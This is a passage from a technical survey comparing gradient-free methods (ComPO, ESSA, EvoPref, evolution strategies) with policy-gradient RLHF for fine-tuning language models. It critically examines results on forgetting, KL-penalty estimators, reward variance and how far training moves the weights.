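This rule determines the average direction of the update. Let g⁺ and g⁻ be the gradients of the log-likelihoods of the preferred and dispreferred responses. The perturbations that pass the test form a wedge, with a positive slope for the first response and a negative slope for the second. By symmetry, the middle of the wedge points along

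g⁺/|g⁺| − g⁻/|g⁻|,

whereas DPO moves along g⁺ − g⁻ for a single pair. Suppose that g⁺ is (1, 0) and g⁻ is (2, 1). DPO's direction is then (−1, −1), which changes the two log-likelihoods at rates of −1 and −3, so both responses become less likely. ComPO's direction is about (0.11, −0.45), with rates of +0.11 and −0.24, which is the intended result.

Backpropagation could compute g⁺ and g⁻ exactly, and an optimizer could then take the same step. ComPO's protection against likelihood displacement comes from its definition of an improvement, which a gradient method could also use. The main experiments compare ComPO with DPO's loss and don't include a gradient step in ComPO's direction, so they can't show that any benefit comes from avoiding gradients.

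### Finding a direction with 1,600 bits

The practical version of ComPO alters only the output layer, which has about 130 million weights in Mistral-7B. For that model, each update tests 1,600 random perturbations of the layer, adds them up with the appropriate signs and scales the sum to length 1. It then sets every entry smaller than 0.00022 in magnitude to zero, which leaves about 1% of the entries nonzero. If fewer than about 20% of the perturbations pass the test, ComPO skips the update.

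That few comparisons are not enough to find an arbitrary direction among 130 million weights. The theory therefore assumes that the gradient is sparse, meaning that a small share of the weights accounts for most of it. The number of comparisons needed then grows with the number of important weights, and only logarithmically with the total number of weights.

The threshold is based on the assumption that the gradient is sparse, but doesn't confirm it. A random vector with 130 million entries, scaled to length 1, would also have about 1.2% of its entries above 0.00022 in magnitude. In one test with Mistral-7B-Instruct, keeping about 1% of the entries gave a win rate of 19.2%, compared with 15.7% for keeping them all. That fits a sparse gradient, but removing entries also shortens the step, which could explain part of the gain.

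The convergence proof also assumes that some hidden score f ranks all models exactly as the comparison rule does. This can't hold in general. Suppose model A gives the preferred and dispreferred responses log-likelihoods of −10 and −10, model B gives them −8 and −7, and model C gives them −9 and −11. A and B tie under the rule, and so do B and C, so f must rate all three equally. But C beats A, so f must also rate C above A. No score can do both, so the proof doesn't cover a model that can reach all three settings.

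### What ComPO adds to models trained with gradients

Chen and colleagues first set aside "noisy" pairs, whose two responses have log-likelihoods within 3 of each other under the reference model. They trained with DPO on the remaining "clean" pairs, then ran ComPO on 100 noisy ones. The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers with its own. The rates are length-controlled, or statistically adjusted to reduce the advantage of longer answers.

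| Model | Before preference training | DPO, all pairs | DPO, clean pairs | DPO, clean pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Base | 7.3 | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 16.5 | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 3.2 | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 24.1 | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

Every ComPO result in the table starts from a model that gradient descent had already trained on preferences. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, DPO on clean pairs added 8.9 points and ComPO added another 2.9. ComPO also added 0.8 to 2.1 points to three models trained with SimPO, another gradient-based preference method. These experiments support using comparisons to refine such models, but they don't show that comparisons could replace the earlier training.

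The gain for Mistral-7B-Instruct is also less certain than it appears in the table. The model's score of 26.2% matches the best of five runs in a later test with the same number of perturbations. Those runs averaged 25.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points, so the average gain over DPO was about 1 point. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark that doesn't adjust for length, the model's score fell from 14.4% with DPO to 10.5%. Its answers had become shorter, which may explain some of the drop.

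The 2026 version of ComPO adds control over drift from the reference policy. The model generates responses to unlabelled prompts, and ComPO measures how much more likely, per token, these responses are under the current policy than under the reference. If this measure, d̂, exceeds a threshold τ, ComPO divides the step size by 1 + ρ(d̂ − τ), where ρ sets how strongly excess drift reduces the step.

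ComPO's adjustment only slows further movement, whereas RLHF's KL penalty changes the direction of the update and can pull a policy back toward the reference. Chen and colleagues prove that a stricter version of ComPO, which rejects any update beyond a fixed KL divergence, stays within that limit, but the proof doesn't apply to the version they tested.

Compared with ordinary ComPO, slowing the updates raised length-controlled win rates from 16.2% to 17.4% for Qwen3-4B-Base, from 12.4% to 12.7% for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and from 40.0% to 42.1% for Gemma-3-4B. Reusing batches that had previously produced an update added another 0.4 to 1.1 points. All three models had also gone through DPO first.

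### ESSA's search over a few numbers

Training fewer weights is another way to make gradient-free search practical. *ESSA* (Korotyshova, Shaposhnikov et al., 2025) starts with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes a model's weight matrices and adds to each one the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, LoRA at rank 16 reduces the number of trainable weights from 16.8 million to 131,000.

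ESSA shrinks the search further with singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into patterns, each multiplied by a number that sets its strength. ESSA keeps the patterns fixed and searches only over these numbers (32 in the example), or sometimes only the largest of them. It optimizes them with CMA-ES, an evolution strategy that learns which changes work well together. CMA-ES normally stores an entry for every pair of numbers it adjusts, so it is impractical for adjusting millions of numbers.

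The patterns come from gradient descent, which ESSA uses to train the added matrices to imitate written solutions before the search begins. CMA-ES can then strengthen or weaken these patterns, but it can't create new ones.

The first version of the ESSA paper tested the method on mathematics to avoid the complications of learned reward models. With ESSA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B passed 80% on GSM8K in under 25 minutes on eight processors, while GRPO needed more than 50 minutes to get close. The abstract of the latest version reports that ESSA matches or exceeds GRPO with LoRA on two preference datasets, HelpSteer2 and HH-RLHF. That result is more directly relevant to RLHF than the mathematics results, but it is hard to assess because the abstract gives no scores.

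### EvoPref and the problem of measuring a population

*EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolves a population of 32 LoRA adapters (sets of added weights) for Mistral-7B-Instruct. A reward model scores each adapter for helpfulness, the safety classifier Llama Guard scores it for harmlessness, and 100 questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark measure its honesty. Selection favours adapters that no other adapter beats on all three scores and, among those, the ones least like the rest. An archive also keeps good adapters with different combinations of scores.

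The researchers present EvoPref as a remedy for preference collapse, which they blame on gradient descent. However, Xiao and colleagues traced a form of preference collapse to the KL term in the objective. The table compares EvoPref with gradient methods and simpler searches, using medians over 30 runs. Coverage is the share of 50 prompt groups on which accuracy exceeds 60%. ORPO is a variant of DPO that needs no reference model.

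| Method | RewardBench accuracy | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.9 | 67.1 |
| ORPO | 75.0 | 70.0 |
| Random search | 71.3 | 68.8 |
| CMA-ES | 74.0 | 72.5 |
| EvoPref without diversity pressure in selection | 74.0 | 70.0 |
| EvoPref without the archive | 73.1 | 71.2 |
| EvoPref | 75.5 | 82.5 |

Removing either of EvoPref's diversity mechanisms lowers its coverage to about ORPO's level. Its advantage therefore seems to come from deliberately keeping varied adapters, and one could also keep a varied set of models trained by gradient descent.

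The random-search result is hard to interpret because the comparison has no row for the untrained model. If Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored about 71% on RewardBench, random search barely improved it. The CMA-ES baseline must have been a simplified version, but the paper doesn't say which. The adapters have about 6.8 million weights, so ordinary CMA-ES would need to store a covariance matrix with some 46 trillion entries, far more than would fit in the 24 gigabytes of memory reported for the baseline.

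RewardBench is also an odd test for a policy, because it was designed to check whether reward models score the better of two given responses higher. A policy writes responses, and the description of the experiments doesn't explain how the researchers used one to judge them. They could have compared the probabilities it gives the two responses, but a policy can rank two existing responses correctly and still write a poor one.

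EvoPref does better on the diversity measures because its final archive contains 187 adapters on average, while DPO and ORPO each produce one model, and answers from many models will vary more than answers from one. A single adapter chosen for safety scored 74.8% on RewardBench, about the same as DPO. Coverage measures accuracy across topics, so it doesn't show whether the adapters serve people who want different answers to the same prompt.

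The safety and honesty tests overlap with the training. The single adapter gave safe responses to 93.8% of adversarial prompts, compared with 89.7% for ORPO, but the judge was Llama Guard, which had also guided the search. The final TruthfulQA test of 817 questions included the 100 used to select adapters. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that their automated scores are an imperfect measure of human preferences and that they did no human evaluation.

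### Changing only the optimizer

To isolate the optimizer's effect, researchers would need to train one copy of a model with PPO and another with ES, using the same human comparisons, reward model, starting policy and KL penalty. People would then compare the results. None of the studies above does this with a large language model. ComPO has no separate reward model and starts after gradient-based preference training. ZPG and ZSPO were tested only on small grids with simulated voters. EvoPref changes the objective and the number of models as well as the optimizer.

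Among these methods, ESSA's comparison with GRPO on preference data comes closest to isolating the effect of the optimizer, but ESSA trains far fewer parameters than GRPO, so the two can reach different sets of policies. WebGPT compared PPO with best-of-64 using a fixed reward model and human judges, but best-of-64 leaves the weights unchanged.

The missing experiment would need no more human labels for training than ordinary RLHF. Hoy and colleagues' shorter ES runs required scoring about 600,000 responses per task, which a reward model could do without further human input. After that, people would only have to judge the finished models.

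## Why policy-gradient training stays close to the starting model

The best-developed evidence that policy gradients keep a model near its starting point comes from comparing reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Both methods use gradient descent and can reach the same accuracy on a new task, but supervised fine-tuning tends to erase more of the model's earlier abilities.

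### Forgetting at equal accuracy

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and software tool use. Their reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, and no KL penalty. Their supervised runs used the same prompts with correct answers from outside sources, such as DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry. They then tested the models on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of common sense, factual knowledge, instruction following and programming.

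Forgetting depends on settings such as the learning rate, so the experiments used dozens of models trained with each method and compared the best trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping old abilities. As GRPO improved on the new task, its scores on the old benchmarks barely changed. Supervised fine-tuning matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply in mathematics.

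One experiment tested what predicts forgetting, using a task small enough to train to convergence hundreds of times. A small network first learned to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits as odd or even. It gave the odd-or-even label by naming a digit, and any even digit was correct for an even image, so many different policies could score perfectly. The network was then trained on the digits alone, and forgetting was measured by how much worse it became at classifying clothing.

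The best predictor of forgetting was KL(π_ref ‖ π), measured on the digits, where π_ref is the network before fine-tuning. A quadratic curve in this quantity explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, and both training methods followed the same curve. The RLHF penalty uses the opposite direction, KL(π ‖ π_ref), which explained 93%. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained 34% to 58%. In the language models, the KL fit was weaker, at 71%.

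Shenfeld and colleagues also found the perfect labelling of the digits that was closest to the network's original behaviour. Supervised fine-tuning on this labelling caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of a model trained with reinforcement learning gave the same trade-off between learning the new task and forgetting as that model. Gradient-based imitation can therefore preserve earlier abilities well if the answers it imitates are close to what the model would already produce.

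### The nearest of many perfect policies

When the reward is pass or fail, every policy that always passes is optimal. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, policy gradient training converges to the optimal policy with the lowest KL divergence from the starting model. Their proof treats training as a series of projections, each of which finds the closest member of a set.

Each round begins by projecting the current policy p onto the set of perfect policies. Let p(S) be the probability that p answers correctly, and let p_S be p with the wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. For any perfect policy q,

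KL(q ‖ p) = KL(q ‖ p_S) − ln p(S).

The last term doesn't depend on q, so the closest perfect policy is p_S. We can draw from p_S by sampling answers until one passes, which requires no gradient.

The round ends by projecting p_S back onto the policies that the network can represent. This is where the policy gradient comes in. Its average over sampled responses is

Σ p(y) r(y) ∇log π(y) = p(S) × Σ p_S(y) ∇log π(y).

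The sum on the right is the direction supervised fine-tuning would move the weights if the training answers came from p_S. A policy gradient step therefore trains the model to imitate its own correct answers, with a step size proportional to the model's success rate. Under the theorem's conditions, repeated rounds lead to the nearest perfect policy that the network can represent.

The earlier responses A, B and C have starting probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If A is wrong and the others are right, the nearest policy that is always right gives B 75% of the time and C 25%, and it is 0.92 nats from the starting model. Supervised training on a data set in which every answer is C would lead to an equally accurate policy 2.30 nats away.

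The theorem assumes that the network's possible policies form an exponential family, a mathematically simple kind of set. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that a neural network's policies generally don't. The theorem also assumes that the projection onto this set is exact, or that its errors add up to a finite total over training. An ordinary gradient step only begins the projection, so this second assumption can fail even in the three-response example.

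The table shows what happens if each response has its own weight and the policy takes many small, exact gradient steps.

| Policy | A | B | C | KL from start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Policy gradient at 90% accuracy | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| Nearest policy with 90% accuracy | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Policy gradient at 99% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 1.02 |
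| Nearest policy with 99% accuracy | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.86 |

The policy gradient stays fairly close to the starting model but does not reach the nearest policy. As in the earlier example of a vanishing best response, the likelier response gets the larger gradient, so B gains faster than C although both are correct. With unlimited training, the policy approaches one that always gives B, at a KL divergence of 1.20 nats from the starting model. In this example, the policy gradient favours answers that are already likely, which keeps the KL divergence low but makes the answers less varied.

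### Fresh answers from the model itself

Reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Both use gradients, so gradient descent alone can't explain the gap. Shenfeld and colleagues tested two differences between the methods that might explain it. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own latest answers, and it also makes wrong answers less likely.

They trained on the chemistry task with a simplified REINFORCE that ignores wrong answers, which amounts to imitating the model's own latest correct ones. This behaved like GRPO, while SimPO, which learns from correct and incorrect answers written by other models, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. The benefit therefore came from using on-policy data, whether or not it included wrong answers.

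In *Retaining by Doing* (2025), Chen, Razin and colleagues reached the same conclusion with larger models. (This is not the group that developed ComPO.) They trained models on one task at a time and tested them on the others, and on mathematics and two safety benchmarks. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and MMLU tests general knowledge. Each cell in the table gives the gain on the trained task, then the average loss on the other tasks, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

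| Model | Trained task | Supervised | REINFORCE | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| | MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| | Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| | MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| | Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

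Plain REINFORCE caused little forgetting even though it lacks GRPO's normalized advantage. But models trained with it also learned less on most tasks, which could account for some of their retention. GRPO's results are stronger evidence because it improved performance on Countdown far more than supervised fine-tuning did, with no loss on other tasks.

The answers also have to be sampled from the current model as it trains. Chen and colleagues tested a method they call Self-SFT, in which they sampled five answers per prompt from the starting model, kept the correct ones and trained on them for two epochs (passes through the data). After training on MMLU this way, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 points after GRPO.

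The projection argument does not easily explain that result. Correct answers sampled from the starting model come from p_S, the nearest perfect policy, so they should be an ideal target. Repeated training on a few fixed answers may pull the model toward those exact texts instead of the whole distribution they came from. When Chen and colleagues generated new answers at the start of each epoch, most of the forgetting disappeared and accuracy matched or exceeded that of ordinary supervised fine-tuning.

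The two groups disagree about how well KL divergence predicts forgetting. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.52 between the two across models, methods and tasks. With Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on MMLU, Self-SFT had a lower KL divergence than training on another model's answers (3.0 versus 9.2) but caused slightly more forgetting (14.0 points versus 11.9). They estimated KL from 100 examples, so noise may explain part of the disagreement.

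They also offer a different explanation, which Lambert adopts in his textbook. Supervised fine-tuning draws its samples from the target distribution, so the model has to cover all of them. Reinforcement learning draws its samples from the model itself, so training can shift the part of the model's behaviour nearest the new task without changing the rest.

Chen and colleagues simulated forgetting with two bell curves, one for old knowledge and one for the new task. When the policy also had two bell curves, reinforcement learning moved one to the new task and left the other nearly intact, while supervised training lost 12% of the overlap with the old knowledge. When the policy had only one, reinforcement learning lost slightly more than supervised training did. Reinforcement learning also began to cause forgetting when the new task was far from anything the policy already did. This suggests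 that retention depends on whether pretraining has already produced behaviour close to what the reward favours.

These experiments all change the data but keep gradient descent, so they show that gradients aren't sufficient for retention, but not whether they are necessary. Evolution strategies can test this because they also score the model's own fresh answers, but they don't imitate the correct ones, which is a step the projection argument requires.

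### Sparse updates and rounding

Another possible explanation for retention is that reinforcement learning changes few weights. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models before and after training. Reinforcement learning and preference methods such as DPO left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights effectively unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% for supervised fine-tuning. The changed weights were spread across nearly all layers.

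The type of data again seems to matter more than the algorithm. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own correct answers, 91.2% of the weights stayed the same. DPO on data unlike the model's own outputs left only about 7% of them unchanged.

Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Most developers store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with about two or three significant digits. As with evolution strategies, rounding can erase a change smaller than the gap between neighbouring values. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in 32-bit precision, the models performed identically but the sparsity disappeared. Reinforcement learning had changed weights throughout the model, mostly by amounts that bfloat16 would have rounded away.

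Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, also question how Mukherjee and colleagues counted changes. The count ignored differences of up to 0.00001, but bfloat16 values near 0.001 are less than 0.00001 apart, so it could miss real changes. Using a test suited to bfloat16, Zhu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning left 36% to 92% of stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate.

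Zhu and colleagues argue that training favors some weights over others and that rounding reveals this preference. The training software keeps its running totals in 32-bit precision, so small changes in a consistent direction can build up until they are large enough to survive rounding. The researchers compared five models trained from the same starting point with different data and algorithms. In one typical layer, for any two models, 55% to 60% of the weights that changed in either model changed in both, compared with the 37% to 47% expected by chance.

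Their explanation starts from the small change each policy-gradient step makes to the model's outputs. In a pretrained network, moving the weights even slightly in some directions changes the outputs a lot, so a step that changes them little must mostly go in other directions. Measuring this sensitivity directly takes too much computation in large models, so Zhu and colleagues used the largest entries in a simplified version of each weight matrix as a stand-in. They call these entries principal weights.

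Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict. When the researchers updated only the principal half of the weights, the model learned poorly. When they updated only the other half and the small weights, about 70% of the total, the model closely followed the path it took in full training.

Researchers tested whether pretraining causes the pattern by rotating some layers of a model in a way that left its outputs unchanged. The overlap with an ordinary run fell to chance in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. However, a rotation mixes the positions of the weights, so some of the drop may come from the change of coordinates rather than a change in what the model learned.

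Two models, one trained with DPO and one with SimPO, showed the same signs of avoiding principal weights. Both methods train on stored preference pairs, so the pattern isn't limited to policy gradients. It also isn't a good explanation for retention, because weight changes predicted forgetting poorly in Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments.

### Training without the penalty, or with a faulty one

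Three of these groups ran the test proposed earlier by training models with β set to zero. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO with no penalty, and their models still forgot little. Chen and colleagues compared GRPO with β = 0.05 and β = 0, and found similar gains and losses in every case except the Llama models trained on IFEval. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with the penalty and 68.8% without it.

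The clipping in PPO and GRPO may partly replace the penalty. Zhu and colleagues show that for small steps, clipping keeps the KL divergence of each update within a limit. But Chen and colleagues made only one update per batch of answers, so clipping never took effect, and their models still forgot little.

All these language-model runs used rewards that a program can verify. Once a model answers every training problem correctly, changing it further can't increase the reward. A learned reward model's scores usually have no such maximum, which may be why *Back to Basics* found that models became less coherent without the penalty.

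A badly implemented KL penalty can be worse than none. *A Comedy of Estimators* compares ways of estimating the KL divergence from sampled tokens. The simplest estimate, K1, is log π(y) − log π_ref(y). Developers can subtract it from the reward, as standard RLHF does, or put it in the loss and differentiate it. Because the reference policy is fixed, differentiating K1 leaves only ∇log π(y), which averages to zero over the policy's own samples. The penalty then adds noise to the gradient without keeping the policy close to the reference. In tests with the penalty coefficient β between 0.05 and 1, putting K1 in the loss made training unstable for Qwen2.5-7B at two values of β and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every value except 0.1.

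K3, the other common estimate, is π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 − log(π_ref(y)/π(y)). It has less noise than K1, but it can push the policy further from the reference when developers subtract it from the reward. Suppose the reference gives two responses, A and B, equal probability, and the policy has drifted to 0.75 for A and 0.25 for B. K1 is 0.41 for A and −0.69 for B, so subtracting it favours B and moves the policy back. K3 is 0.07 for A and 0.31 for B, so subtracting it favours A and moves the policy further away. Both average 0.13, the true KL divergence. In the experiments, training with K3 in the reward collapsed.

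The KL penalty can use either the K1 or the K3 estimator, placed in either the reward or the loss. Of these four combinations, only K1 in the reward gives the correct gradient on average. Correct gradients led to better results both on mathematics, which the models had trained on, and on college science questions, which they hadn't. Training was stable with K3 in the loss, as in GRPO, even though this optimizes a different divergence. The penalty also helped stabilize training on answers from an out-of-date version of the policy.

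These errors come from differentiating an estimate or multiplying it by ∇log π(y). An evolution strategy that samples its responses uses only the estimate's value, so K1 and K3 would both give it the correct penalty on average.

### When rewards barely differ

Policy-gradient training may also stay close to the starting model because the policy's likely responses all receive similar rewards. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that this similarity slows training. They measure how much the rewards differ using the reward variance, which is the average squared difference between a response's reward and the policy's mean reward.

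In the earlier example of a policy with one weight, rewards of 2 and 1 gave a gradient of 0.25. If the reward model instead gives 2 and 1.99, it still ranks the responses correctly, but the gradient falls to 0.0025. The gradient also becomes tiny if the policy almost never produces one of the responses, however different the rewards are.

Razin and colleagues show that the time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the reward variance raised to the power −1/3. If the variance falls by a factor of 1,000, this minimum time becomes ten times longer. This holds whether improvement is measured by the reward model's score or by what people actually want.

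A more accurate reward model can therefore be less effective for training. Razin and colleagues prove that, for a policy with a separate weight for each response, training with a reward model that ranks every pair correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly. The inaccurate model only needs to separate the responses that the policy often produces, even if it misranks the rare ones. In experiments with models of up to 8 billion weights, training on a reward model sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, because the reward model's scores varied more.

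They also prove that the best reward model depends on the language model being trained, because two language models can differ in which responses they are likely to produce. They don't compare policy gradients with gradient-free methods, but the choice of optimizer should matter too. For best-of-N, scores of 2 and 1.99 work as well as 2 and 1, because only their order counts. But best-of-N is more vulnerable to a reward model's rare mistakes. If a reward model greatly overrates a bad response that has a probability of one in 1,000, the response at first contributes little to the average policy gradient, while best-of-1,000 will sample it at least once about 63% of the time.

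Some policy-gradient methods, such as GRPO, can partly compensate for small differences in reward by magnifying them through normalization. But GRPO learns nothing from a group whose rewards are all the same. If a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only 0.8% of groups of eight contain a success. An evolution strategy that converts its copies' rewards to z-scores takes steps of about the same length however little those rewards differ, so it keeps moving when a plain policy gradient would nearly stop.

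## How far gradient-free training drifts

An evolution strategy (ES) keeps taking full-sized steps even after it has learned its task. To measure how those extra steps affect the model's other abilities, Abdi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Countdown with ES and with GRPO. During training, they tested it on HellaSwag, where a model picks the most sensible continuation of a short passage.

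With ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling and ended about 10% below its best level. With GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady. After 500 steps, the ES model's weights were roughly 1,000 times as far from their starting values as the GRPO model's. Abdi and colleagues conclude that the large movement causes the forgetting, but both could also increase as training continues without one causing the other. They tested forgetting with one model, one training task and one benchmark.

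### Four tasks in a row

Hoy and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on Countdown, mathematics, chemistry and BoolQ in turn. They used 100 ES steps per task and no KL penalty for either method. After each task they tested general knowledge with MMLU and instruction following with IFEval. The distance in the table is the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes since the start.

| After training on | Distance, ES | Distance, GRPO | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
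|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 77.5 | 77.5 | 79.7 | 79.7 |
| Countdown | 87.3 | 1.00 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 80.0 | 80.6 |
| Mathematics | 122.8 | 1.15 | 76.2 | 77.5 | 82.6 | 80.6 |
| Chemistry | 150.0 | 1.65 | 74.6 | 78.0 | 82.3 | 81.7 |
| BoolQ | 173.0 | 1.84 | 73.8 | 78.3 | 81.9 | 78.4 |

ES moved the weights 87 to 107 times as far as GRPO did. Only 2% to 4% of the weights stayed within 0.00001 of their starting values under ES, compared with 88% under GRPO. Over the four tasks, ES lost 3.7 points on MMLU and gained 2.2 on IFEval, while GRPO gained 0.8 on MMLU and lost 1.3 on IFEval. The MMLU result is more reliable because MMLU has 14,042 questions and a sampling error of about 0.4 points, while IFEval has 541 prompts and an error of about 1.7.

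With ES, the model also lost some of what it had learned earlier in the sequence. Averaged over three seeds, Countdown accuracy fell from 74.5% just after training to 64.9% after the fourth task, though results varied widely between seeds by then. With GRPO, it went from 69.2% to 70.5%. In a single run with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Countdown accuracy dropped from 37.4% to 20.3% with ES and rose from 37.8% to 40.3% with GRPO.

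At least one of ES's side effects was helpful. Training on Countdown and mathematics raised the Qwen model's chemistry score from 63.8% to 69.5% before it had seen any chemistry problems, whereas GRPO showed little such transfer.

### A random walk through the weights

The distances in the ES column follow from a short calculation that doesn't involve the tasks. If the reward is flat, the copies' scores differ only by chance, and their z-scores are independent of the noise vectors. For a single weight, one update is α/N times the sum of Zₙεₙ over the N copies. Each εₙ has variance 1, so the update has variance (α²/N²) ΣZₙ². Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation makes the squared z-scores add up to N, so the variance is α²/N.

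On a flat reward, successive steps are independent, so their variances add. After T steps the variance is α²T/N for each weight, and summing over all d weights gives

average of ‖θ_T − θ₀‖² = α²Td/N.

Hoy and colleagues used α = 0.00075 and N = 30 on a model with 4.02 billion weights. For T = 100 steps, the formula gives a squared distance of about 7,540, or a distance of 87, and the measured distance is 87.3. For 200, 300 and 400 steps, it gives 123, 150 and 174, and the measured distances are 123, 150 and 173. An ES run with random numbers in place of rewards would therefore have moved the weights about as far.

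In longer, 500-step runs on Countdown, the squared distance grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of steps. The growth rate was 3.6% below the formula's prediction for Qwen and 2.4% above it for Llama. The large weight matrices, which contain nearly all the weights, each came within 10% of the prediction. The exceptions were small sets of weights that rescale the signal between layers. In Llama, most of these moved quickly at first and then levelled off.

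The theory predicts that drift levels off where the reward is curved. If a random change to a weight lowers the reward, copies whose noise reverses the change tend to score higher, so the next updates pull the weight back. If this pull removes 10% of the displacement at each step, the variance settles at about five times the variance added by one step's random movement, however long training lasts. In a flat direction, nothing pulls the weight back, so its variance keeps growing.

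A policy gradient has no comparable source of movement because it multiplies each reward by ∇log π(y), which is zero for any weight that doesn't affect the probability of the sampled response. A noisy reward can make the step too long or point it in the wrong direction, but it can't move that weight. In the Qwen run, GRPO's distance from its starting weights levelled off after about 50 steps. GRPO's learning rate declined over the run while ES's step size stayed constant, which probably explains part of the difference.

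Gradient-based training also accumulates noise. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) studies supervised fine-tuning on narrow data and finds two kinds of forgetting. The model soon stops showing some abilities in its outputs. Much later, noise accumulated over many updates can erode the internal representations that support those abilities.

### Why the trained task survives

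ES can move the weights this far without harming the trained task because it trains under noise of a similar size. After T steps with N copies, each weight's random displacement has a standard deviation of α√(T/N). Hoy and colleagues set α to half of σ, the scale of the noise added to each copy. With 30 copies, the standard deviation of the displacement reaches σ after 120 steps. At 100 steps it is 0.0014, just under σ, which is 0.0015.

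The finished model's random drift from its starting point is thus about as large as the noise added to a single copy. ES favors weights whose noisy copies do well on the training problems, so performance on the trained task has to hold up under noise of that size, but ES doesn't check whether other abilities do too. The drift grows to 1.6σ by 300 steps and 2σ by 500. This fits the much sharper losses on earlier tasks after 300 steps per task than after 100, and the continued decline on HellaSwag.

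The same picture explains why accuracy held up when Hoy and colleagues mixed the weights of the finished ES and GRPO models in proportions of 25:75, 50:50 and 75:25. The mixtures' accuracy stayed close to or above a straight line between the two models' scores. If the models had relied on incompatible changes, the mixtures would have done worse than both. The two solutions are linearly connected, meaning that a straight path through weight space joins them with no drop in accuracy along the way.

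That path consists almost entirely of ES's random displacement, since the GRPO model has barely moved from the starting point. Moving along it toward the GRPO model mostly shrinks the displacement, and even the full displacement does little harm to performance on the trained task. The test is therefore weak evidence that the two methods learned the same thing.

After training on Countdown, the ES and GRPO updates were almost perpendicular, with a cosine of 0.0001 between them. Multiplying the cosine by the lengths of the two updates gives a dot product of about 0.0087. If both updates contained the same useful part and were otherwise unrelated, that part would have a length of √0.0087, or about 0.09, which is 9% of the length of GRPO's update and 0.1% of ES's. This suggests that either most of GRPO's update is also unnecessary for the task, or the two methods improve the model through largely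 different changes.

Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, identified the weights that changed most under evolution strategies (ES) and under GRPO. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 72 of the 100 largest changes under ES were in normalization weights, which rescale signals between layers, while all 100 under GRPO were in the table that converts tokens into numbers. Rounding may account for some of this. Many normalization weights are close to 1, and if the researchers stored them in bfloat16, those weights can change only in steps of at least 0.004.

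They also tested how much of ES's movement is needed for the trained task. Undoing every weight change of 0.0015 or less removed 78% to 93% of the changes, depending on the model, but accuracy on the task stayed broadly stable. They conclude that a small set of larger changes produces the gains. But the test doesn't show that the useful changes are rare. In Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the 8% of changes that remained made up 41% of the squared distance, and those changes would also contain about 41% of a small useful shift spread evenly over all the weights and hidden under random noise.

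### Distance in weights and distance in behaviour

After the first task, ES had moved the model's weights 87 times as far as GRPO had, but had changed the model's answers less. On Countdown, Hoy and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the original model of 0.21 nats for ES and 0.38 for GRPO. Per unit of squared distance, GRPO changed the outputs about 14,000 times as much as ES did.

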